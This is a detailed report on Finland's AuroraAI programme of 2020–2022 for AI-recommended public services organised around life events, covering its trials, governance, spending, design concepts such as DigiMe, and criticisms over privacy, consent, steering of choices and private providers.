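# Finland's AuroraAI programme for AI-driven public services, 2020–2022

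## Where AuroraAI came from and who ran it

AuroraAI was a programme of the Finnish Ministry of Finance that ran from 31 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. The ministry wanted to arrange public services around events in people's lives, and to build the AuroraAI network, a shared technical system through which AI would recommend the right service to a person at the right time. The programme ended on schedule and below its budget. Its final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari, 2023), says that three organisations took over its software and training material, and that evaluators hired by the ministry concluded it had broadly delivered what the ministry had ordered. Some outside researchers are much more critical and say that it never produced a working AI.

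The programme's staff used two terms in nearly everything they wrote: "life event" and "human-centric". A life event is a change in a person's life, such as moving away to study or getting divorced, that creates a need for several services at once. Those services usually belong to different offices, and the person has to find them one by one. The ministry (Valtiovarainministeriö in Finnish) used "human-centric" to describe the alternative, in which agencies organise services around a person's whole situation instead of each agency's own task. *Implementation of the national AuroraAI programme*, the ministry's English summary, explains that it applied the same idea to companies and their "business-related events". Tupasela's University of Helsinki study, *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI*, describes the concept as a kind of AI assistant for citizens that would also ease the burden on the state's finances.

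### The preliminary study and its three trials

The Ministry of Finance presented its work on AuroraAI as a response to proposals from Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme. The Minister of Economic Affairs, Mika Lintilä, launched that programme in May 2017 to make Finland a leader in applying AI, as the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019) recounts. AuroraAI focused on public services and was separate from both that programme and the industry-focused Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme, which Lintilä set up on 13 November 2020 and which Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2021) covers.

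In spring 2018 the Ministry of Finance picked three life events to experiment with: moving to a place of study, staying in work by developing one's skills, and the wellbeing of children and parents when family relations change. According to the final report of the second trial, *#AuroraAI TP2. Kiinni työelämässä osaamisen kehittymisen avulla*, the ministry acted on the advice of a group called DigiNYT, and more than fifty organisations joined in that spring. DigiNYT consisted mostly of senior officials. Its chair was Olli-Pekka Heinonen, head of the National Agency for Education, and its deputy chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who also chaired Lintilä's AI programme.

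A formal preliminary study followed, from 15 September 2018 to 28 February 2019. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment reports that the state put €1 million into the trials and planning in 2018. Most of what is known about the results comes from Valtiovarainministeriö's *AuroraAI*, the development plan that closed the study in March 2019. The programme's advocates wrote the plan, but they were fairly open about what had gone wrong.

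The cities of Tampere and Turku ran the trial on moving to a place of study. They surveyed students about their wellbeing and grouped them by their answers. The survey suggested that safety, public transport, the urban environment and even recycling mattered a good deal to students, although city staff had assumed that the cities played only a small part in students' lives. The cities also tried out advice chatbots. Tampere's went live on a student organisation's website in autumn 2018, and the team learned that students used it only if it was prominent on the page and advertised. Turku connected a test version of its bot to the trial network in late February 2019, days before the study ended.

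The trial on staying in work came closest to the later idea of AI that recommends services. The National Agency for Education led it, together with the education and economy ministries, and aimed it at adult students in the Tampere region who were about to graduate and were heading for construction or software. Two companies, Osaamisbotti and Headai, built a prototype that worked in four steps:

1. The user described their skills in ordinary language, and the software translated the description into the terms that employers use in job advertisements.
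2. It searched more than 400,000 public advertisements, dating from the start of 2018 onwards, for the best match, and displayed the skills on which the match rested.
3. It listed skills that the advertisements called for and the user's profile lacked.
4. It pointed to courses that would fill the gap.

Nearly everyone whom the team observed or interviewed found suitable jobs and courses this way, but the evidence is thin because the team took no quantitative measure of success. People who listed general skills such as "sales" or "project work" got equally general jobs. The software ranked jobs by closeness of fit, so it could offer a skilled metalworker with management experience more shop-floor work, and some users felt that the AI did not value their skills. The developers admitted that they had not foreseen this, and they had no good remedy, because a search for management posts might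 suggest that the same metalworker run an IT firm. The wording of the consent request also put some users off, and they worried that the company would sell their data. The team did not get as far as exchanging data between a public authority and a service provider, although later plans for AuroraAI depended on data moving between organisations.

Nineteen organisations took part in the third trial, on changing family relations. They built five chatbots with different functions, from one that explained terms to one that used AI to give targeted advice. In the Vaasa region they combined survey answers with population-register data to show how families with children were doing, and managers could use the results to see which services worked for which groups. The participants concluded that existing law prevented authorities from giving people the data held about them in a useful form, and prevented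 organisations from sharing that data with one another. They also could not say who would be responsible for assessing the effects on data protection when a network of organisations develops a service together.

Alongside the trials, the Population Register Centre built a first experimental version of the network. Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä studied whether blockchain tokens could reward the organisations that contributed services to it. They advised against building the whole network as one open blockchain system because it was too complex.

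### From the plan to the appointment decision

The development plan covered 2019–2023 and was aimed at whichever government took office after the coming election. The Ministry of Finance asked for €100 million over four years, with €20 million a year in 2020 and 2021 and €30 million a year in 2022 and 2023. With that money it expected to start ten to twenty "service ecosystems", groups of public, private and voluntary organisations that would jointly serve people in one life event. In June 2019 the steering group of Lintilä's AI programme also recommended in its closing report that the government adopt the AuroraAI model.

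Prime Minister Sanna Marin's government programme included a commitment to continue developing the AuroraAI network, which was meant to make everyday life and business run more smoothly in a secure and ethically sustainable way. AuroraAI received €11.2 million for 2020–2022, compared with the €70 million the plan had foreseen for those three years.

In its appointment decision, the document that formally set up the programme, the ministry gave it three tasks, which Ruostetsaari lists:

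- to develop the AuroraAI network, as the technical basis for offering public services by life event and with the help of AI, and to have it ready for organisations to adopt by the end of 2022;
- to develop an operating model, a way of working with which public bodies could support people's life events and companies' business events, partly by using the network;
- to build up skills in public bodies, both in human-centric work and in the use of AI.

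Only the first of these is mainly about technology. In December 2021, members of the programme's steering group remarked that the name "AuroraAI" could mislead people, because the programme developed much besides AI. By then it was too late to change the name.

In April 2020 the programme manager, Ira Alanko, told Parliament's Committee for the Future that the programme would create twelve service ecosystems by the end of 2022, one for each of three life events in each of four municipalities. She said these would provide lessons for spreading the concept across the country (Alanko, 2020, *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunnalle*). She also warned that the concept might be hard to carry out if EU rules required AI to be entirely free of risk.

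### Who decided what

The ministry's public-sector ICT department, JulkICT, controlled the programme. The department's management group made decisions on policy and administration, and a programme manager led a small team inside the department. For about the first year, the team had little other oversight. A cooperation group formed in 2020 kept outside organisations informed, collected their comments and tried to connect their projects to AuroraAI, but it did not steer the programme.

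The ministry added two steering groups in 2021. One dealt only with the network. Its members, who represented the ministry and the two organisations building the software, approved the network's plans and any major changes to them. The other covered the whole programme and also included other ministries, the benefits agency Kela, the Tax Administration, several cities and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, a research centre. Jarkko Levasma of the Ministry of Finance chaired its first meeting on 3 December 2021, according to the minutes (Valtiovarainministeriö, *AuroraAI-ohjelman ohjausryhmä, 1. kokous*, 2021), when just under thirteen months of the three-year programme remained. Under its work plan, the group was to meet six times and write advisory recommendations for the period after the programme. The evaluators later found that the management structure had become fully able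 to support the programme only towards the end. They advised the ministry to think hard before again using a department's ordinary management group to run such a programme.

Most of the building happened outside the ministry:

- The Digital and Population Data Services Agency (DVV), which began work in January 2020 and took over the role of the Population Register Centre, developed the core components of the network.
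- DigiFinland, a state-owned development company, made the interfaces that people would actually see, among them a chatbot.
- HAUS, a training company for the public sector, runs the website that collects the programme's training courses, tools and worked examples.

An ethics board held all its meetings in private and submitted its final report in December 2022. Much of the programme's other work was unusually open. The team held an online meeting every two weeks that anyone could join, and it usually drew 40 to 70 people from state agencies, municipalities, charities and companies. Almost 1,700 people had registered in the programme's online discussion forum by the end.

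Two officials worked on AuroraAI from the preliminary study to the final meeting. Aleksi Kopponen, a senior specialist at the ministry, and Niko Ruostetsaari, then a coordinator there, coordinated the study and signed the foreword to the 2019 plan. Alanko was programme manager in spring 2020, but Ruostetsaari held the post by December 2021. Kopponen served alongside him as a secretary to the steering group and edited a volume on human-centric public administration that gathered the programme's lessons. At the last meeting, on 16 February 2023, Kopponen presented that volume and Ruostetsaari presented the final report, after which the group accepted the report and declared the programme over, according to Valtiovarainministeriö's *AuroraAI-ohjelman ohjausryhmä, 6. kokous* (2023). The programme's own manager therefore produced the final report, and the bodies that had directed the programme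 approved it. This is more of a concern for the report's verdicts than for its dates and sums of money.

### The money

The programme spent €9.719 million of its €11.2 million budget. The ministry assigned €750,000 of the remainder to DVV to maintain the network and make small improvements in 2023. If DVV used all of it, total spending would be €10.469 million, about €730,000 under budget.

About 85% of the budget went to technical infrastructure, mainly the projects at DVV and DigiFinland. Ruostetsaari counts some non-software work as infrastructure, such as studies of life events and a trial of digital payment vouchers, so the share spent on software was somewhat lower. The two tasks concerned with working methods and skills still shared only a small part of the budget, and the team merged them in 2022.

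The underspending emerged late in the programme. By December 2021 officials had committed about 87% of the budget and expected to use all of it, although they already knew that fewer services than hoped would join the network as pilots. In the end, DVV's project and the work on the operating model cost less than planned, and the ministry paid out less than it had set aside in grants for organisations to connect their services to the network.

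## The makers' case: services arranged around a person's life

The officials behind AuroraAI thought Finnish public services suffered from the way the state divides its work. Each agency carries out the tasks the law gives it and plans its spending around them. No law makes anyone responsible for coordinating services across agencies for the person who uses them. In its 2019 development plan, the Ministry of Finance argued that agencies therefore find it hard to justify spending on anything that crosses their boundaries, and people end up going from one office to the next.

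In *Towards Participatory Digital Society Using the Digital Twin Paradigm* (2020), Kopponen, Ruostetsaari and computer scientists at the University of Helsinki made a more academic version of the argument. They observed that governments have usually treated social problems as complicated, dividing responsibility among organisations that each solve their share from their own point of view. Computer systems then copy these divisions. The team thought that this approach fails with complex problems such as climate change, and that public services should become more proactive and respond to people's needs as they emerge.

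The ministry accepted that the existing arrangement works well for anything a person can settle in a single visit. It works badly for someone who has, say, debts, poor health and no job, because each office deals with only one of these problems. As a result, some services have more capacity than people need, while others run short. The ministry reasoned that if agencies shared an understanding of people's whole situations, people would get services that fit, their wellbeing would improve, and the state would waste less money.

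The financial argument depended on "failure demand" (*häiriökysyntä*), the ministry's term for demand that gives the customer nothing of value, such as a visit to an office that can only send them on to another. The ministry thought budgeting made this worse, because when politicians steer agencies by counting visits, more visits look like success, so agencies hire more staff and costs rise. According to the plan, research had shown that failure demand could account for up to 80% of running costs in some organisations. The ministry named neither the organisations nor the research, and an upper limit for some organisations gives little idea of what a typical Finnish agency could save.

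The ministry also pointed to a long-term gap in the public finances of almost 4% of GDP, or about €10 billion a year at the 2023 level. Many public employees were about to retire, and the ministry saw a chance to raise productivity by using technology as they left. But it also said in the plan that AI would change what staff do without reducing the amount of work, and it did not reconcile the two expectations.

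*Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022), a study partly written by staff of the Ministry of Finance and DVV, reported that the ethics board could not tell whether AuroraAI was mainly about the national economy or about helping individuals reach their own goals. The two can conflict, since a person's goals may require more public services.

### From a life event to a recommendation

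In October 2020 the programme presented its whole concept as a sequence on one slide, which Tupasela reproduces and translates. With some detail from the 2019 plan, it runs as follows:

1. The organisers choose a life event and identify the people who go through it, such as students moving to a new town.
2. They collect data on these people's wellbeing from surveys, official registers and information that people choose to share.
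3. Software sorts the people into clusters with similar wellbeing.
4. Public, private and voluntary organisations connect their services to the AuroraAI network.
5. An algorithm compares the available services with the needs of each cluster, and a service ecosystem forms around the life event.
6. A person describes their own situation, for instance by filling in "How am I doing?", and receives recommendations.
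7. The person gives feedback, and the system uses machine learning to improve its later recommendations.

Managers and service providers could use the clusters to see which groups were doing badly, decide whom to help first and plan how much of each service to offer. The network could also use them to interpret an individual's data. The ministry believed that the only objective way to understand one person was to compare them with a large number of others. Leikas and colleagues point out that streaming platforms do much the same when they combine a viewer's own history with the habits of similar viewers. The ethics board wanted to know how this would work for people at the edge of a cluster, who have less in common with the people at its centre.

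The designers also described a person's life more formally, as a "state machine", a computer-science model of something that is always in one state and can move to others. Each life situation was a state, made up of all the data that services in the network held about the person, in anonymous form and in different places. When the data changed, the person moved to a new state, and the designers regarded that move as a life event. By this definition, a divorce counts as a life event only once it appears in the data. The number of possible states is almost infinite, so nobody could write a rule for each one, which helps explain why the designers wanted software that would learn from what had helped similar people before.

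For this to work, very different services had to be able to exchange information. The ministry stressed that AuroraAI was a way of connecting services, not a website or a portal. The services would connect through a common interface, a shared set of technical rules for sending requests and data, and each would have a description that computers could read. Even a local swimming pool could join without changing, and the network could recommend it alongside a chatbot or an online form.

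The ministry thought the network would also help agencies meet an existing duty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority that cannot deal with a matter must try to direct the customer to the one that can. With AuroraAI, the authority could pass the request back into the network, where another authority, a company or a charity could take it up.

Services would compete for recommendations. The plan gives the example of a university town where several colleges and companies run advice chatbots for students. As users report their experiences, the network starts to recommend the bots that answer best, and the most successful might be one that uses the other bots as sources. The ministry expected poor combinations of services to disappear gradually in this way. It wanted private companies to take part, which later became one of the more disputed features of the design.

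The ministry had several kinds of AI in mind for matching people with services. Language software would identify a person's needs from an ordinary written or spoken description. A machine-learning model, trained on data about people and the services they had used, would predict which services a new user was likely to need, and users' ratings would help adjust it. Other software would choose from thousands of services and put the selected ones in a sensible order. For example, someone applying for social assistance has to supply bank details, so the system would request these first and save the official some work.

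Tupasela, who sat on the ethics board, objects that the programme never explained what technology would produce the recommendations. This objection is slightly too strong, because the 2019 plan names broad types of machine learning. But the plan does not specify a model, its training data or a standard of accuracy, and the 2020 slide marks the steps that depend on AI only with pictures of a brain made of circuits.

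### The problem of data

Training such a system requires a great deal of information about people and about what happened to them after they used a service. Finnish authorities keep health, tax and criminal records apart so that no single authority can see everything. The programme therefore planned to let individuals combine their own data, an approach known as MyData. Users would decide which services could see which information, track how the services used it, and be able to withdraw their consent. The ministry admitted that the legal work needed to bring this approach into public services had barely begun.

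The approach protects people from a state that knows too much. But it also makes machine learning harder, according to *MLOps Challenges in Multi-Organization Setup* (Granlund, Kopponen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on running machine-learning systems across several organisations. People release their data only when they want to, so no large data set is readily available. The data they supply themselves can also be wrong or even manipulated. Organisations could share trained models instead of the underlying records, but each model would reflect only the data its owner held, not the full set that only the citizen could put together.

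Collecting feedback was similarly difficult. Users were completely anonymous in the early plans, but without a record of each user after a visit, the designers could not find out whether the advice had helped. They therefore moved towards stored profiles and an AuroraAI account, which reopened the question of privacy.

### DigiMe and the citizen digital twin

DigiMe (*digiminä* in Finnish) was the programme's name for the digital profile that would represent a person in the network. The user would choose some of their data and turn it into a temporary summary for a particular situation. The network could then use the summary without being able to trace it to the person or the original records. A student looking for help with money, for example, might share their income and housing situation but not their name or medical history. In early 2022 the ethics board was still unsure whether DigiMe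 would be an app, a visible part of other services, or something that ran in the background.

The profile covered eight dimensions of wellbeing, which the programme took from a 2009 report by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others:

- material living standards, meaning income, consumption and wealth
- health
- education
- personal activities, including work
- political voice and governance
- social connections and relationships
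- the environment, now and in the future
- insecurity, both economic and physical

In their 2009 report, Stiglitz and his co-authors wanted governments to look beyond GDP when measuring how a society was doing, and they offered the dimensions as a guide for policy. AuroraAI's designers also used them for populations, as in the student survey in Tampere and Turku, but DigiMe applied them to individuals. Leikas and colleagues doubt that Stiglitz and his co-authors intended this. Some of the dimensions are also hard to apply to individuals. A city that learns its residents suffer from air pollution can act on it, but a recommendation engine can do little for one resident with the same complaint.

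In their academic work, Kopponen and his co-authors developed a closely related idea, the "citizen digital twin". In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a real object, such as a machine, that is updated with data from the object and used to test what might happen to it. In the 2020 paper, they proposed doing something similar for people, with a "citizen 360-data model" that describes a person's characteristics as a user of services. Information systems could then suggest actions and offer services tailored to individuals on a mass scale.

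*Empowering Citizens With Digital Twins* (Kopponen, Hahto and colleagues, 2022) puts more emphasis on how citizens themselves could use the digital twin to benefit from information about them. According to Tupasela, who quotes the paper, it also describes the twin as a basis for the strategic guidance of service development, so the twin was also meant for the people who plan services.

The most speculative version appears in a book chapter by Kopponen, Villman and colleagues (2022), *Artificial Intelligence Lenses*. They observe that governments and companies influence the goals people set for themselves. As a remedy, they suggest that people create a character from their digital twin and use it to simulate paths their lives might take. The programme's slogans, among them "Let Your Digital Twin Empower You", reflected the same hope that people would gain control over their lives by studying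 their own data.

### "How am I doing?"

The questionnaire "How am I doing?" (*Mitä minulle kuuluu*) was a much simpler way into the system. Users would answer ten questions about their life situation, and software would suggest services based on their answers. The questions came from 3X10D, a survey that several Finnish charities developed with government funding between 2015 and 2019 to identify the needs of young people. The survey covers physical, social and cognitive matters, as well as how a person is managing in general. AuroraAI's developers thought the questionnaire would be especially useful for young people.

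A 17-year-old who has just moved to Turku to study might give answers suggesting that she is healthy and coping with her courses but has nobody to talk to. The software groups her with new students who gave similar answers and compares her needs and theirs with descriptions of local services. It might then suggest a student association, a sports club and an online chat with a youth worker. If she tries the sports club and reports that it helped, the system becomes a little more likely to suggest sports clubs to similar students. In a fuller version, she could also agree to share her study records so that the system could take account of her course and timetable.

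The developers would also have to decide how low her answers must be before the system suggests professional help. This decision makes the promised savings uncertain. Young people in Finland often wait weeks or months for mental health services. The ethics board warned that if the threshold were wrong, the system might send these services teenagers with ordinary troubles who would never have thought of asking for help, and the queues would grow.

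The Evangelical Lutheran Church, which had a seat on the ethics board, wanted to use the questionnaire differently, in an app for the camps that 15-year-olds attend before confirmation. The app was meant to find out how the teenagers were doing and help them talk to camp counsellors about their problems. These conversations could be worthwhile even if the software's recommendations were poor.

### The 2022 deadline and the longer vision

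The network itself was the only part of this that had to be ready by the end of 2022. In February 2022, Leikas and colleagues described current work on the first phase of the technical platform and its recommendation engine, and on new ways of using data about people's needs to manage public services. The platform's immediate purpose was to help people find suitable services more easily.

People in the programme thought it might take a couple of decades to introduce the full version of DigiMe and automatic personal recommendations. AuroraAI might then act as a "life guide" that drew on decades of a person's history to predict what they would need next. Users might also set goals, such as finding a job, losing weight or saving money, and ask the AI for a plan. Officials would organise all public services around continuous data on people's wellbeing.

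The 2019 plan made this distinction less clearly. It covered the years up to 2023 and listed predicting people's needs among the uses of AI in AuroraAI, with no warning that this might be decades away. The ministry received far less money than it had asked for, so some narrowing of the aims was unsurprising. Even so, organisations that joined early had reason to expect more than a better way to search for services.

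Kopponen, Hahto and colleagues kept to the larger idea after the programme ended. In their handbook chapter *Personalised public services powered by AI* (2024), they present the AuroraAI network as an example of a system that uses AI to combine services for a person's particular needs, and write that it can be integrated into thousands of existing services.

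## The objections: privacy, autonomy and public consent

In autumn 2020 the programme set up an ethics board to keep its work human-centric, ethical and responsible. The board's fifteen member organisations included two universities, ministries, NGOs, the associations of municipalities and of technology companies, the state research centre VTT, the Lutheran Church and DVV, which also supplied the board's coordinator. According to *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, the board concentrated on AuroraAI's non-technical side: its values, its picture of society and the power it would give to those who ran it.

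The board held six themed meetings in 2020 and 2021. They covered the thinking behind the programme, "How am I doing?" and DigiMe, the recommendation engine, service ecosystems, the law on personal data and competition, and equality. The board used this work to write two reports for the programme's leaders. Its final report followed in December 2022, the programme's last month.

The board's members thought AI could usefully help people find services, as long as using personal details to improve the results did not compromise people's privacy. They warmly supported networks of services for life events, since almost everyone goes through at least one event that is complicated and stressful. They also liked using data to learn what different groups need, but wanted the privacy questions examined very closely. Leikas and colleagues describe the board's recommendations as concrete and practical,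 but they report only the worries behind them, without setting out the measures.

Most of what is known about the board comes from people who were close to it. Tupasela was a member. Marko Latvanen, who co-wrote the 2022 study, worked for DVV and led AuroraAI's ethics team, according to a conference biography, MyData's *Marko Latvanen*. Other co-authors came from VTT and the Ministry of Finance. They knew the programme well, and the study is surprisingly blunt given that the programme's own staff helped write it, but it is still weak evidence on how much the board achieved.

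### The warnings of 2019

Officials had raised many of the same objections before the programme began. In *Etiikka-työkokonaisuuden suositukset*, the ethics recommendations of the preliminary study, Haataja and Latvanen (2019) asked who would be accountable for a bad recommendation, and how anyone could judge advice whose effects might appear only years later. They drafted an ethical code with eight principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and people's control over information about themselves. They wanted a single organisation to have final responsibility for the network, and a separate group of experts to monitor its ethics. Companies and agencies that joined would have to commit to the code and would face sanctions if they broke it.

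They also said every user should be able to find out who owned the service, which organisations belonged to the network, what rights the user had when something went wrong, and, in plain language, how the service worked. They admitted that algorithms would be a problem because private companies seldom let others inspect theirs.

The Ministry of Finance then invited comments on its development plan. The Ministry of Justice sent a twelve-page reply under the title of the request, *Lausuntopyyntö kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n kehittämis- ja toimintasuunnitelmasta vuosille 2019-2023* (Maunu, 2019). It supported the aim of reaching people sooner, such as young people at risk of exclusion or adults falling into debt. But it pointed out that such problems often deepen slowly and have no clear starting point, which makes them hard to fit into a system built around life events. It found the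 plan abstract, with little on risks and the benefits taken almost for granted. It also considered the requested funding far too large for such a general plan, and wanted the state to pay in small portions tied to results.

Several other bodies replied to the same request. The Office of the Chancellor of Justice (Oikeuskanslerinvirasto, 2019) could not tell how AuroraAI would protect users' legal rights or meet constitutional requirements for good administration, partly because the designers had not yet decided this. The Ministry of Defence (Puolustusministeriö, 2019) found the concept clear but the security arrangements described in little detail, and advised starting with simple services where security would not matter much. CSC, the state's IT centre for science, asked the programme to deal with bias in its data and to use its terms more carefully. The Data Protection Ombudsman's office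 (Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto, 2019) welcomed the plan's recognition that data-protection law and fundamental rights apply to AI as they stand.

### Anonymity and consent

Under the early plans, users were anonymous, and the network could at most have recognised a returning visitor by an IP address. When the designers moved to stored profiles and accounts, the board held that the programme had to redo its privacy analysis from scratch. Both designs had drawbacks, because an anonymous AuroraAI would be only a clever search service that kept no record of its users, while one that learned would need the histories of a great many people.

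The Ministry of Justice had noticed the same difficulty in 2019. It doubted that anonymous statistics could support the kind of advice officials already give by telephone, and thought useful help would often require data about the individual. It added that Finland's fairly small population limits how far anyone can rely on anonymised data.

The Ministry of Justice was also sceptical of the plan's reliance on consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) discourages public authorities from relying on consent to process data, and member states cannot change its rules on consent. People were unlikely to understand how far their data might travel in a growing network, and might agree to more than they needed to. The ministry noted that the plan had almost nothing on people who preferred to share no data, or on whether they would still get equally good public services.

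The Ministries of Finance and Justice also disagreed over who would be responsible for personal data. The Ministry of Finance claimed in its data-protection assessment that the network would neither collect nor process personal data, and that only the connected services would. The Ministry of Justice could not see how a technical platform could avoid processing personal data. It also warned that if each provider assessed only its own service, nobody would assess how the whole network affected a person's rights. For example, a swimming pool might handle someone's age properly and a debt adviser might handle their income properly, but the combined data could still reveal more than the person expected.

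The ethics board later asked whether users could track their data, see a full list of the connected providers, find out which of them held the data, and block one they did not trust.

By 2023 the official position had hardly changed. In the final report, Ruostetsaari writes that organisations operating in the network are responsible for the personal data they process, as "controllers" under the GDPR, who decide why and how to use the data. DVV and DigiFinland started regular meetings on data protection in autumn 2021, more than two years after the consultation, to look for practical solutions. The official position makes clear whom a user could hold to account for a particular record, but the Ministry of Justice had already found essentially the same answer inadequate because it leaves out the effect of the network as a whole.

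### Steering people's choices

AuroraAI's advocates promised that it would give people more control over their lives. In the *Automating Society Report 2020*, published by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi argued that it could also steer people. They reasoned, in a passage Tupasela quotes, that how a system presents options and when it makes or withholds a suggestion affect what people choose. AuroraAI would therefore influence which benefits people applied for and which health services they used. If its recommendations worked, they would raise or lower the use of services, and public spending with it.

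A student who qualifies for a housing benefit but never sees it suggested may not apply, and the state saves money even if no one intended it. The Ministry of Finance had promoted AuroraAI partly on the savings it would bring, so it had an interest in what the system recommended. No critic has shown that the ministry planned to withhold recommendations to save money, but the design needed some protection against that.

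The law may offer some protection. The Ministry of Justice observed that the plan seemed to depend on profiling Finns, and that the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Even targeted advertising can fall under this rule. Whether a recommendation would presumably depends on how much it matters to the person, so a suggestion about social assistance is more likely to fall under it than one about a swimming pool.

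Santeri Räisänen, a researcher in technology studies at the University of Helsinki, examined the programme's idea of the citizen in *Machinic, inadequate, entrepreneurial* (2024). As Tupasela summarises the article, AuroraAI drew on the idea that government should produce responsible consumers, who choose among public and private welfare services through AI. Tupasela himself sees AuroraAI as an attempt to build self-help and personal responsibility into technology, and finds it ironic that state officials would then have set the standard for a good or productive citizen.

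The programme's side answered these criticisms most directly at a panel discussion in November 2023, which Räisänen describes in *What we learned from AuroraAI*, a post for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. Ruostetsaari called the concerns of Tupasela and of Nina Wessberg, a VTT researcher and co-author of the 2022 study, "dystopian fantasy". He said the concerns came from some early plans and did not describe the technology the programme later developed. His own examples were modest. The police might remind someone that their passport was about to expire, or the Tax Administration might tell a customer that another agency handled their problem.

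Ruostetsaari had a point if the critics were judging finished software, since a passport reminder poses little threat to anyone's autonomy. But the grander ideas lasted beyond the early years. In 2022, Kopponen and his co-authors were still writing about simulating the paths a person's life might take. Tupasela told the panel that many of the simpler conveniences needed no AI, only more careful thought about procedures and how information moves between offices. Räisänen adds that the politics of a design remain part of a technology's social significance even if the plans fail.

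### Goals, rewards and the good life

AuroraAI's developers considered going further than suggestions. An unpublished slide deck from 2022, which Tupasela attributes to Zaibatsu, proposed that the system would first help users assess their lives and then motivate them to pursue goals. Game-like features would "hook" people on improving their situation and save public money as they took better care of themselves. The deck also gave "why not?" as a reason. Users would receive unspecified rewards for reaching their goals and would then set new ones.

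The idea raised concerns about what would count as an improvement and who would decide. The developers eventually dropped the rewards because they realised that any reward from the government would express an official view of how people ought to live. They also discussed letting users choose their own goals, but the same problem remained. If someone's goal was to lie on a beach drinking beer, the system would have to either help or declare the goal unsuitable. They abandoned that version as well.

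Tupasela thinks the scheme resembled social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, and notes that the EU's AI Act has since restricted the practice. The comparison is a little strong, since he mentions rewards but no penalties. Still, a reward that some people can earn more easily than others is not harmless. An exercise goal, for example, would be easier for a healthy student with spare time than for a single parent working nights.

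This is the clearest case of the programme changing course over an ethical objection. Tupasela credits the change to the developers' own realisation and does not say whether the ethics board contributed.

### Private companies in a public network

AuroraAI was also meant to include private services, and in discussions that Tupasela describes, several participants asked whether the programme could limit which companies joined. Excluding some might break competition rules, but admitting all of them could lead a state service to recommend crystal healing to someone in treatment for cancer. Public healthcare providers were especially worried because they have a duty to base their advice on evidence.

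Respondents to the 2019 consultation had already raised the role of business. The Prime Minister's Office (VNK, 2019) reminded the planners that private companies always seek a profit and said the programme should take this into account early. The Ministry of Defence doubted that companies would build competing services at their own cost and risk, which might leave users with little real choice. The Ministry of Justice could not always tell whether the plan was about providing public services or selling commercial ones through a public network. It asked how the programme could be open to every willing company while admitting only those that would handle personal data safely and lawfully.

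The Ministry of Justice also objected to the idea that authorities could meet their duty to advise by passing requests back into the network for a company or charity to take up. An authority cannot leave a question unanswered on the assumption that a charity will deal with it, and under the constitution it cannot hand this duty to an outside body without a basis in law.

The programme responded with a competition law study, completed in December 2021. It examined AuroraAI's effect on the market for digital services and the risk that the network might count as state aid, which EU law restricts. According to Ruostetsaari's summary, the study found that the network was an economic activity but would have no significant effect on the market or on similar businesses. Companies were unlikely to create anything equivalent, so the state had grounds for providing the network as a public task, although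 someone still had to make sure that this task had a basis in law. The chatbot had commercial rivals, but the study found that their market was already so crowded that one more bot would not disturb it.

A separate review of the law on shared digital services in public administration concluded that the network probably did not need a specific legal provision, but that the safest course in the longer term would be to write the network into that law, for example as a recommendation service.

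These findings were useful to the programme, but they do not settle the question about crystal healing. They concern the harm a public network might do to other businesses, whereas the healthcare providers feared harm to patients. The programme could have required evidence of effectiveness from every health service, public or private, which would have excluded unproven treatments without favouring particular companies. Haataja and Latvanen's proposal for a binding code with sanctions could have been a starting point, but somebody would still have had to check thousands of services.

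### Crowded services and people who struggle with technology

The ethics board warned that a badly set threshold could lengthen the queues for young people's mental health services, an example of how recommendations affect public spending. Better software cannot fully solve this problem, because even an accurate system might identify more young people who need help than the services have staff to see. Neither Leikas and colleagues nor Ruostetsaari reports how the programme would have handled this.

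The board was equally worried that AuroraAI would mostly help capable people and leave behind some minorities and those who struggle with digital services. A user had to answer a questionnaire, describe their situation in words or agree to share official records, each of which takes some skill. They also had to understand what sharing information with a large network meant and think critically about the suggestions they received. Even confident users would find the recommendations hard to judge if the AI could not explain them.

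The Ministry of Justice had similarly said that people in difficult circumstances may lack the energy to manage their data. Someone with debts, an illness and no job is the kind of person AuroraAI was supposed to help, but is perhaps among the least likely to sort through consent settings. The ministry also saw a risk to language rights if public services moved to a network that worked only in Finnish.

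The programme did support some public education. It worked with the University of Helsinki on a free online course on AI ethics and made it possible to complete the course in Finnish and Swedish. But most of its training was for staff of public bodies. An ethics course is also unlikely to reach many of the people the board had in mind, who would need someone to help them use the service.

### The missing public

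Haataja and Latvanen said in 2019 that wide public hearings were necessary on every part of AuroraAI, including its aims. They proposed surveys, focus groups and workshops, with open reporting on how the results affected the design. During the preliminary study, some citizens answered a survey through a panel connected to Suomi.fi, the state's portal for public services. But Leikas and colleagues report that the programme did not involve users in the design, although this is considered essential in Finnish public projects. The programme had difficulty engaging the public directly, so it invited organisations to represent citizens on the ethics board.

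Tupasela likewise found the programme almost invisible to the public. Anyone could attend its fortnightly meetings, but they mainly served people from public bodies and companies, and an ordinary user would first have had to know that the meetings existed.

The programme's defence was that its larger vision might take decades to realise, so it made no sense to ask citizens to evaluate it yet. Leikas and colleagues accept that this is a practical argument, but reply that the current work consisted of steps towards the vision and was motivated by it. If the public rejected the vision, it would be better to know before agencies had reorganised their services to achieve it.

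There is also some evidence that people can discuss such systems without technical training. Leikas and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Drobotowicz, Kauppinen and Kujala, who interviewed 21 Finnish residents and held a design workshop about AI in public services. Participants wanted to know why a service existed, how it would affect them and who could see their data. They also wanted the option to withdraw consent and talk to a human being. Few mentioned bias, which appears in most expert guidelines. The group was too small to represent the country, but its questions were similar to those the Ministry of Justice and the ethics board had asked.

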